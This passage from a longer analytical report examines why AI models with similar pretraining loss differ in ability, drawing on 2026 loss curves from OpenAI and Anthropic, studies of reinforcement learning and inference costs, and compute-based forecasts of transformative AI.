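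Time horizons, which change more steadily, give some idea of how fast such a change should be. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cybersecurity task that models complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. If failure is equally likely in every hour of work, a model with an 80% time horizon of one hour completes a ten-hour task 11% of the time. After three doublings, or about 14 months, a model would complete the same task 76% of the time. Models first succeeded on The Last Ones in April 2026, and complete success on the much harder network followed within eight months. So either progress was faster than the February trend, as the institute had already noticed with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, or success on the new network depended on something that time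 horizons do not measure well.

We also can't tell how much of the improvement came from lower loss, because OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on reinforcement learning and alignment as well as pretraining. The test is better evidence about the last step of the argument, which is whether knowing that models are improving lets us predict what they will be able to do. The institute had designed the network, tested earlier models on similar ones and tracked the trend for years, but its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote when he announced the results, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

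## Why models with the same loss can differ in ability

OpenAI's GPT-4o (released May 2024) and o3 (released April 2025) have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Kaplan uses such comparisons to show what loss does not measure. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, lists figures for two more OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | ECI score |
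|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

These scores come from Anthropic's version of the index. Epoch AI's own estimate for o3 is 147, with a 90% interval from 145 to 149.

A difference of 22 points is large. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, a leading model of late 2026, scores 166, so o3's score is closer to Astra's than to GPT-4o's.

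Lower loss did improve scores. GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI did not train to reason at length, has a loss 0.028 below GPT-4o's and scores 10 points higher. But it scores 12 points lower than o3, even though o3's loss is higher.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have similar losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. OpenAI's change of tokenizer could hide some improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but the change came too early to affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o3.

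### How reinforcement learning changes a model

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write. Reinforcement learning changes which of the possible continuations the model tends to produce. For problems with checkable answers, it works like this:

1. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation or a coding task with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts. It picks each token at random, according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
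3. The program checks the attempts and rewards the successful ones.
4. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable.

The developer repeats this over many problems. Suppose a base model answers a certain kind of question immediately 90% of the time and works through the problem first the other 10%, because the writers in its training text did so in those proportions. If 10% of its immediate answers and 60% of its worked answers are right, it succeeds 15% of the time overall (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60%).

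Worked answers earn more rewards, so training makes them more common. Once the model gives worked answers to 95% of the questions, it succeeds 57.5% of the time, although it has become no better at either approach.

The same change makes the model worse at predicting human text. The base model's 90-to-10 split matches what authors do, and its average loss on that choice is 0.33. After training, the model gives only a 5% probability to what 90% of authors do, and its average loss rises to 2.70. The published loss is the base model's, so it does not change. Measuring the loss again after training would not reveal the gain either, and might make the better problem-solver look worse.

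Real training can change how often a model uses an approach it already has, and it can also teach the model to notice its own mistakes, try another method or divide a problem into parts. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* says that OpenAI trained these models with large-scale reinforcement learning on *chains of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

All this is easiest where success is easy to check. Epoch AI found that progress has sped up in mathematics and programming, but warns that it may not have done so in tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Dangerous abilities probably differ in the same way. A program can immediately check whether a model has broken into a test computer, but nobody can quickly check whether a plan to mislead an experienced official over several months would work.

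### Longer reasoning, tools and parallel attempts

A trained model's success also depends on *inference compute*, the compute it uses while working on a task. A model does roughly the same number of operations for each token it writes, however hard the question is. If it writes more tokens before answering, it can do more operations in total and use earlier results in later steps.

For example, a model that multiplies 347 by 68 without writing out any steps has to produce the first digits of 23,596 immediately. If it first writes that 347 × 60 is 20,820 and 347 × 8 is 2,776, it only has to add them.

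A test of pretraining loss gives the model no chance to reason first, because it must immediately assign a probability to each next token of someone else's text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

Tools let a model do things it cannot do on its own. In its chain of thought, o3 can search the web, crop an image or run Python code. A model that is poor at predicting the digits of a long multiplication can get them all right by running one line of Python, with no change in its loss.

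A user can also run many attempts in parallel and choose among them. If a program can check the answers, one correct attempt is enough. Otherwise the user can take the most common answer. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and gives no particular wrong answer more than 10% of the time. One attempt will probably fail, but the most common answer in 100 attempts will almost certainly be right. Taking the most common answer doesn't work if the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

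An early test of o3 shows the effect of both training and inference compute. GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7%, and a version with 172 times the compute scored 87.5%, according to ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). The extra compute roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. However, OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles, which may account for part of its lead over GPT-4o.

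### Ivanov's study of open-weight models

We cannot infer from a few pairs of models how fast ability usually rises at a fixed loss. Ivanov estimated this rate in November 2026 from the losses of open-weight models on recent text.

The study covers all the reasoning models with a known base model and a published ECI score, except for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was too large for the available machine. That left 19 models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, released from January 2025 to July 2026. Ivanov fitted a linear formula to their scores:

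ECI = a − b × L + c × t

Here L is the base model's log-perplexity, corrected for its tokenizer, t is the finished model's release date in years, and a, b and c are fitted to the scores. In the formula, c is the number of points by which the score rises each year among models whose base models predict equally well. Its fitted value was 6.9, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0.

Ivanov estimated that the best open-weight score had risen by 13.3 points a year since reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI had used the same method to find a trend of 16.6 points a year for the best models of any kind. The gain at fixed perplexity is 52% of the open-weight trend, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Measuring perplexity on web pages, code or miscellaneous text made little difference. Restricting the fit to one developer's models could change the estimate more, but 52% stayed within the margin of error.

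The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, a close fit even for only 19 models. But the release date stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months apart from pretraining loss. Developers may have used more compute for reinforcement learning, written better practice problems or let their models reason for longer. They may also have trained on the outputs of stronger closed models, or on questions that resembled the benchmarks. The study cannot separate these causes, and some of the gain from training on benchmark-like questions would be in test scores only.

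The estimate also leaves out the first step from ordinary models to reasoning models, because all 19 models were already reasoning models. GPT-4o is an ordinary model, and o3, released 11 months later, is a reasoning model. The formula would predict a gain of about 6 points at equal loss over that period, but the actual gain was 22. Closed models could therefore improve much faster at fixed loss when developers introduce a new kind of training, and perhaps more slowly at other times.

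Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Their developers have more compute for post-training, which suggests that ability at a fixed loss improves faster for these models. But these developers can't copy a stronger competitor as easily as a developer who is behind can, which suggests that it improves more slowly.

The effect of an agreement to cap loss is even harder to predict. Ivanov calculates that, if the result did carry over, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, but this assumes that post-training would keep improving at its past rate. Developers under a cap would probably move researchers and chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which could speed up post-training gains. But their base models would no longer improve, so those gains might run out. The 19 models provide no evidence about which effect would be larger, because base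 models were improving throughout the period.

Even if the result is only roughly right, it matters when loss is used to measure the gap to a dangerous ability. If the ability appeared 14 ECI points above today's best open-weight model, models improving at 6.9 points a year would reach it in about two years without any fall in loss.

### Returns to reinforcement learning compute

How much more ability developers can get from reinforcement learning depends partly on how much compute it takes. A simple count suggests that the model learns little per operation. If a model with 50 billion active parameters makes an attempt of 10,000 tokens, writing the attempt and learning from it takes about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, at eight operations per parameter per token. If the program only marks the attempt right or wrong, the model gets at most one bit of new information. In pretraining, the same compute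 covers about 13,000 tokens, and the model can learn from its error on every one.

The best-known estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who compared two graphs in OpenAI's announcement of o1. As Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains, both show accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% when the compute for reinforcement learning grew 100 times, and from about 20% to 80% when inference compute grew 100 times.

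Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute thus raised accuracy about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. To match the gain from 100 times the inference compute, a developer would need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. (Using 33 points instead of exactly half of 60 gives about 4,300 times.) Ord found the comparisons of o1 with o3 and of o3 with GPT-5 broadly consistent with this.

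Epoch AI doubts the figure will hold. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, and Ord had to read both slopes from a few points. A better method can also change the slope. In one study of reinforcement learning, accuracy rose more than twice as fast with compute under a newer method as under GRPO, a common older one, although the study used far less compute than o1 or o3. At first, OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient, because it was a small part of the total training cost. Epoch AI thinks better and more varied practice tasks have probably improved the returns since then.

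The 10,000-fold figure is therefore better read as a description of early reasoning models on one mathematics test than as a law. Reinforcement learning can also let models complete tasks that they previously failed no matter how much inference compute they used. Epoch AI cites many of the tasks in METR's time-horizon tests as examples.

### Ord and Redwood Research on inference costs

Ord argues that even these gains from reinforcement learning come mainly from longer outputs. In the case of o1, training improved the model somewhat at a fixed length of reasoning, but most of the gain came from learning to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. If that is typical, users have to pay for much of the progress again each time they run a model, whereas a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users. Ord also found moderate evidence that the best models'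 cost per hour of equivalent human work was rising exponentially.

*Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues the opposite. Longer tasks need more tokens, just as they take a person more hours, so if a new model completes tasks ten times as long at ten times the cost, it is no more expensive relative to a person doing the same tasks.

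Redwood's analysis of METR's data found that models completed tasks near the limit of their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and this percentage did not rise from one model to the next. Even when the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, time horizons doubled about every three months.

Much of the disagreement comes from how Ord calculated the hourly cost. He found the budget per task at which a model's time horizon stopped growing, then divided it by the time horizon. But a model's time horizon also depends on its successes on much longer tasks, so the budget must also cover those. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, but by Ord's method it needed a budget of more than $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. Redwood estimates that the method overstates the hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending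 on the model.

Redwood's figures are also biased. Among tasks of the same length, models are likely to succeed on the cheaper ones, which makes successful work look cheap. The absence of a rising trend is better evidence than the 3% figure, since this bias could hide a rise only if it grew from model to model. On METR's tasks, then, rising costs relative to human costs explain little of the recent progress. They may well explain more of the gains from the first reasoning models and of some later results, such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

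Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied 3,208 models and found that the market price of AI, adjusted for quality, fell by about half each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Epoch AI compared two models on the mathematics test FrontierMath and found that the cost of reaching about 27% accuracy fell roughly threefold between April and December 2025. It estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Someone who switches to the cheapest adequate model can benefit from that decline even if the average buyer does not.

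For someone tracking dangerous abilities, the first success matters more than the average price. Epoch AI imagines a task that at first costs $50,000 for an AI to complete. If the price fell at the fastest rate it considers, the task would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. An ordinary customer might wait, but a government or criminal group that needed only one successful attack could pay the $50,000. A test with a small budget would miss the ability, and loss would not reveal it.

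### What pretraining still contributes

Pretraining still matters, because reinforcement learning can only reward the base model's successes if it sometimes succeeds. Suppose the developer collects 64 attempts at each problem. If the base model has a 5% chance of success per attempt, there is a 96% chance that at least one attempt will earn a reward. If it has a 0.1% chance per attempt, that falls to 6%, and most of the compute produces no learning. A better base model succeeds more often, so some problems that were too hard become usable for training.

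If the base model also limits the final result, developers with the same pretraining budget should reach a similar maximum, even if their finished models differ widely. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* examined this in thousands of public models. Models with the same budget could differ greatly after post-training, but the best performance that developers could reliably reach on a given task followed a simple S-shaped curve as the budget grew. For most tasks, this curve stayed about the same over time, which suggests that better post-training brought more models up to the limit without raising it. The main exception was mathematical reasoning. Reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check, as they are in mathematics, so it may be able to raise the limit in such fields.

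Pretraining also affects how much a model can work out without writing anything down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's models reason better without a written chain of thought when their base models have lower perplexity. Epoch AI notes that models' ability to reason in a single pass seems to be improving exponentially, and that reinforcement learning does not seem to be the cause. A model that can reason more in a single pass needs fewer written steps for the same task, so lower loss can also save inference compute.

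These links between the stages cast doubt on one assumption in Ivanov's formula. Because the formula adds the effects of loss and time, it treats a year of progress in post-training as worth 6.9 points for every base model. If stronger base models gain more from the same post-training, the true figure would rise as loss fell, and it would shrink for a developer who could no longer improve the base model. Researchers could test this by giving the same post-training to several base models with different losses and comparing their gains.

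## When loss and ability scores show different speeds of progress

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on its held-out sample of its own code. Outsiders can now compare how fast OpenAI's pretraining progressed with how fast finished models improved, and the two rates differ. Ability scores began to rise faster in 2024, while OpenAI's loss barely changed. In 2026 the loss began to fall several times faster, but ability scores stayed on their earlier trend.

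### OpenAI's loss series and METR's fit

Most of the values below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the two companies' figures.

| Model | Date | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

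Mowshowitz says pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3, after a long flat stretch that began with GPT-4. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5.

In the two-line fit by Cotra and Denain, which leaves out the internal model, loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

A gap of 0.1 would take about four and a half years to close at the older speed and less than eight months at the newer one. A forecaster who used the older speed and placed a dangerous ability at that distance in January 2026 would have expected it in mid-2030. According to METR's steeper line, OpenAI had covered the distance by October 2026.

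The factor of seven depends on how one fits the trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, METR puts the speed-up at roughly four to ten times. If we keep the older speed and change only the newer one, a gap of 0.1 corresponds to between five and a half and fourteen months. The fit has to determine a starting level, two speeds and the date of the break from only thirteen models.

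GPT-4.5 shows how much the choice of comparison matters. If we count only models that set a new lowest loss, the loss fell by 0.114 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 and by 0.115 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The first fall took about 35 months, if we date GPT-3.5 to March 2022 as Epoch AI does, and the second took about 21. By this measure, OpenAI's average speed rose by a factor of only 1.7. This average understates the recent speed, though. GPT-5.5 was no better than GPT-4.5, so nearly all of the second fall came within 2026. The recent speed is high on any reading, and the disagreement is mainly about what to compare it with.

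METR also plotted the losses against the models' release dates. If OpenAI now releases models sooner after training them, the line since February 2026 overstates how fast OpenAI's training has progressed.

The loss can't keep falling at the newer speed indefinitely. From GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761, it would reach zero before the end of 2031, which is impossible for text that is partly unpredictable. To make a forecast, we need to know how soon the fall will slow down, which depends on what caused the fall.

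### Delayed research and idle compute

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called gw argues that OpenAI simply fell behind and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026 and so close to the date of METR's break, as two years of research coming together at once. gw adds that OpenAI is widely known to have failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years. Once it solved that problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research and use chips it had been unable to use well, perhaps in several overlapping steps.

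There was plausibly time for another very large training run between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. gw estimates that five or six months separate the two, and outsiders usually estimate that such a run takes three or four months. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, but calls it the null hypothesis, which other explanations have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

GPT-4.5 only partly fits this account. OpenAI trained this larger base model during the supposed delay, and its loss was clearly lower. But the models that followed had higher losses again, so some of the flat stretch may reflect a choice to build products on smaller base models.

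As a rough check, we can use the scaling formula from the Chinchilla study to convert a fall in loss into growth in effective compute, provided we know the floor. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code, so the table uses three possible values, with the exponents published in 2022. The two middle columns show how much effective compute would have to grow in one year, starting from a loss of 0.90.

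| Assumed floor | Loss falls by 0.022 a year | Loss falls by 0.156 a year | Yearly average, GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 25 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.6 | 1.6 times | about 120 times | 3.4 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | about 19,000 times | 8.8 times |

For comparison, if training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve 2.7-fold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. With all three floors, OpenAI's base models improved much more slowly than that before 2026 and much faster afterwards. Their average over the whole record is still below 11-fold a year, so on these assumptions the faster progress has not yet fully made up for the unusually slow years before 2026.

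This supports gw's account, but the exponents come from older models and a different kind of text. With the smaller exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured and a floor of 0.7, the average over the whole record would be about 36-fold a year, well above the usual trend.

Faster growth in compute is a separate explanation from idle compute. A company that puts idle chips to use gets a one-time jump, whereas one that buys chips at a faster rate can sustain faster progress for as long as it can pay for them. OpenAI has not published the training compute of these models. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that fast progress doesn't require very large training runs. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each to train, and many took far less. They include models that advanced the frontier.

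### AI assistance and measurement effects

AI may also have helped OpenAI's researchers find improvements sooner. This matters most for forecasting, because better models could then speed up research further. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) discusses METR's assessment of Anthropic and concludes that AI-driven growth in research labour had roughly doubled the speed of progress there, without any acceleration in compute.

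The dates fit OpenAI's break less well. A base model released in February or March 2026 was probably in training by late 2025, so its developers had already chosen its main methods. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user guesses that pretraining research takes three to six months to show up in models. dprkay also reads a chart from OpenAI as showing that its researchers' spending on AI doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile. Most of that growth came too late to start the break in February, though it could help explain why loss kept falling.

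Or the break may come partly from the test. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out code. Several features of the test could distort the curve in different ways.

A small sample makes each loss less exact, but every model predicts the same sample, so an unusually hard or easy passage affects them all. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to produce a steady fall over several generations. A narrow sample is a more serious problem. If OpenAI put more code into its training data from 2026, perhaps to build better coding agents, its models would improve more on this test than on ordinary text. Ivanov found that losses on web pages, code and miscellaneous text rise and fall together, which is somewhat reassuring, but that finding comes from open-weight models, not OpenAI's.

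OpenAI changed its tokenizer too early to cause a break in 2026, but the change may have made the speed-up look larger than it was. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary. If it produced 3% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, the loss per token would rise by about 0.03 at this level of loss, which is more than it fell in a year at the older speed. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its base models improved more before 2026 than the curve suggests, and progress sped up less than sevenfold.

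OpenAI could find out how much of the break is real by testing both its old and new base models on fresh text of several kinds. Distinguishing between the other explanations will take longer. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog is gone. Suppose the newer speed lasts another six months and then the older one returns. OpenAI would close 0.078 of a 0.1 gap in those six months and need another year for the remaining 0.022, or 18 months in all. If AI assistance is the main cause, closing the same gap would take less than eight months, and possibly even less as the assistance improves.

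There was no sign of a slowdown in November 2026. OpenAI's internal model has a loss 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, a reduction that would have taken 16 months at the earlier rate. But the chart plots the internal model before its release, so the latest step looks faster than it would if both models were plotted at their release dates.

### Anthropic's loss curve

On 4 December, Kaplan published the corresponding curve for Anthropic. The values below are from 机器之心. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

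| Model | Date | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
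| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The companies used different data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll says METR attributes part of that difference to the years before, when Anthropic's loss kept falling and OpenAI's was fairly flat.

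Simple arithmetic on the table gives a similar result. From Claude 1 to Claude Mythos Preview, the loss fell by 0.063 in 37 months, or 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the November internal model, it fell by 0.025 in seven months, or 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. The second figure exaggerates the recent speed because it compares a released model with an unreleased one. Across the internal models alone, the loss fell at a rate of 0.05 a year, but those models cover only three months.

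Over the full period, Anthropic's loss fell by 28% between Claude 1 and the November internal model, and OpenAI's fell by 26% between GPT-3.5 and its own internal model. The loss floors may differ, so these similar percentages may not represent equal progress. Still, we would expect them if both companies made similar improvements and OpenAI applied most of its own to base models late. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, on other data, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's small sample of code produced the whole acceleration.

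The scores in the last column of the table rise unevenly as the loss falls, which makes forecasting harder. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by only 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.2 to the November internal model, the loss fell six times as much, by 0.012, but the score rose by only 6.9 points. The August internal model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score.

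### Ability scores sped up earlier

Epoch AI's April 2026 study of whether progress has accelerated used four measures that include the effects of post-training: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding test WeirdML V2.

A more flexible curve will almost always fit past data better, so Epoch judged eight types of curve by how well they predicted results that weren't used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added the next result and repeated the process. The main conclusions stayed the same across four ways of preparing the data, one of which counted only models that set a new record.

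For the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate.

Loss and ability scores broke from their trends at different times. Ability scores began rising faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was flat. Between GPT-4o and o3, the score on Anthropic's version of the index rose by 24 points a year with almost no change in loss. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 176.4, the loss fell by 0.141, but the score rose more slowly, by about 17 points a year.

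Epoch's study came out too soon after February 2026 to provide much evidence about a break at that date. METR has since looked for one in the Epoch index and in its own METR Capability Index (MCI), which is part of the evaluations that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Neither index shows a break that matches the one in OpenAI's loss.

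A small speed-up could have gone unnoticed. Epoch's trend for the best models is 16.6 points a year, or about 12 points in nine months. Progress 1.3 times as fast would have added fewer than four points over that period, little more than the uncertainty in a single score. A doubling would have added 12 points, and a sevenfold speed-up about 75. So whatever happened to OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 did not make overall ability grow seven times as fast.

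### METR's explanation of the mismatch

In a short research note on 5 December 2026, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation. According to Techkoll, they think models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as well as in how well their base models predict. A model that gets better at using a long chain of thought will score higher on benchmarks even if its loss hardly changes. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so this skill raises their scores on both.

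Suppose, for example, that before 2026 the scores rose by 16 points a year, with 13 points coming from better use of output tokens and 3 from better base models. If the two contributions then swapped, the loss would fall much faster, but the scores would still rise by 16 points a year. According to the note, the balance between these two sources has differed over time in OpenAI's models.

The explanation accounts for the mismatches in both 2024 and 2026. Its weakness is that, for the total to stay on trend in 2026, gains from long outputs must have slowed by about as much as gains from base models increased. OpenAI may have moved some of its limited chips and researchers from reinforcement learning to pretraining. A model that can solve more problems immediately could also have had less to gain from working through them at length. But no published figures show that either happened at OpenAI,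 and METR describes its notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports.

Other evidence supports one part of the explanation, that loss mainly tracks what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Besides OpenAI's own study of this relation, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects several results that support it. When reasoning models arrived, progress sped up on three of Epoch's four measures but not on the WeirdML index, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be further evidence, since it is roughly what we would expect if progress on the other measures sped up because models learned to use more resources. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

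METR or OpenAI could test the explanation by giving every OpenAI model the same small limit on output tokens. If the explanation is right, the scores should show slow progress until early 2026 and faster progress since.

dprkay raises a different possibility, that scores on a combined index tend to form straight lines whatever the models do. People who write benchmarks respond to the latest models by making harder tests, and developers respond to new benchmarks by training for them. The units are a problem too. In the formula behind Epoch's mathematics index, a model's chance of answering a question depends on the difference between its ability and the question's difficulty. On a standard question, ability levels of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to success rates of 50%, 73% and 88%. These are equal steps by the definition of the scale. Nothing guarantees that they take equal effort to achieve or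 bring a model equally close to a dangerous ability.

A linear trend can change slope even on such a scale, as it did when progress accelerated in 2024. dprkay's suggestion is therefore a reason to be cautious about the lack of a break in 2026, but it doesn't explain why there was none.

### One speed-up per company

Combining companies into one trend can also mislead. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist separated the Epoch index by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The frontier's slope had roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, almost entirely because OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast and overtook the others. The slope for Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. Because it had been somewhat steeper than OpenAI's to begin with, Anthropic then caught up and took the lead.

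If nostalgebraist is right, each company doubled its pace once, at a different time, so the industry did not speed up to four times its original pace. Many people attributed Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help with research. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have sped up by adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, as OpenAI had done a year earlier, in 2024. Nobody credited AI agents for OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

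The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A company can adopt a new training method only once, and its pace of progress may then stay at the new level until someone finds another method. Help from AI agents could grow as the agents improve.

The size of Anthropic's acceleration is also uncertain. dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores in several ways and found that a sudden jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data quite well. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice that pace only recently. A forecaster who confuses a one-time jump with a steeper slope will get the lead time wrong, because only the steeper slope shortens the time needed for every later step.

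Anthropic's loss curve, published after nostalgebraist's post, suggests that reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the change. The loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so Anthropic's base models were improving during the period when its scores began to rise faster. The losses of its late-2025 models would help separate the two causes. If they were still near 0.279 when the scores began to rise faster, reinforcement learning would be the more likely cause, but if they had already fallen most of the way to 0.250, better pretraining probably contributed a good part of the faster rise.

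## Placing dangerous AI on a compute scale

Most people who have estimated how far developers still have to go have used training compute, not loss. They were usually estimating the distance to AI that could transform the economy or do all human intellectual work, which is not quite the same as AI that nobody could contain.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked when a developer could first afford to train a *transformative* model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She considered separately how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms and when somebody could pay for it.

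Nobody had built such a model, so Cotra started from the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence, and asked how much compute had gone into "training" it. Epoch AI summarises the six ways she counted this, which she called biological anchors.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much compute as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 5% |
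| Neural network, short horizon | The model works as fast as a brain and gets feedback within minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes up to about 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes up to about 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP | 20% |
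| Evolution | Training takes as much compute as all nervous systems performed over evolutionary history | 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are far too low.

The horizon is roughly the amount of experience a developer needs to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A developer can score a next-word prediction immediately, but might have to wait months to learn whether a model running a company was doing well. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because it implied a good chance that a training run as large as the one for AlphaStar, a 2019 system that plays the video game StarCraft, would already have been enough.

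The anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, and the middle of Cotra's overall distribution was about 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, or 11.5 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used. She then projected falling chip prices, better algorithms and rising budgets, with spending on one run capped at 1% of the largest country's GDP. She estimated a 10% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

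### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

Cotra located only one point, and Davidson added an earlier one to get a gap. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP and training AI that can do all of them would take 10<sup>36</sup>. The second figure is Cotra's median plus one order of magnitude, because Davidson thought that doing every task would be harder than transforming the economy. He calls the distance between the two figures, four orders of magnitude, the *effective FLOP gap* and thought that anything from about one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

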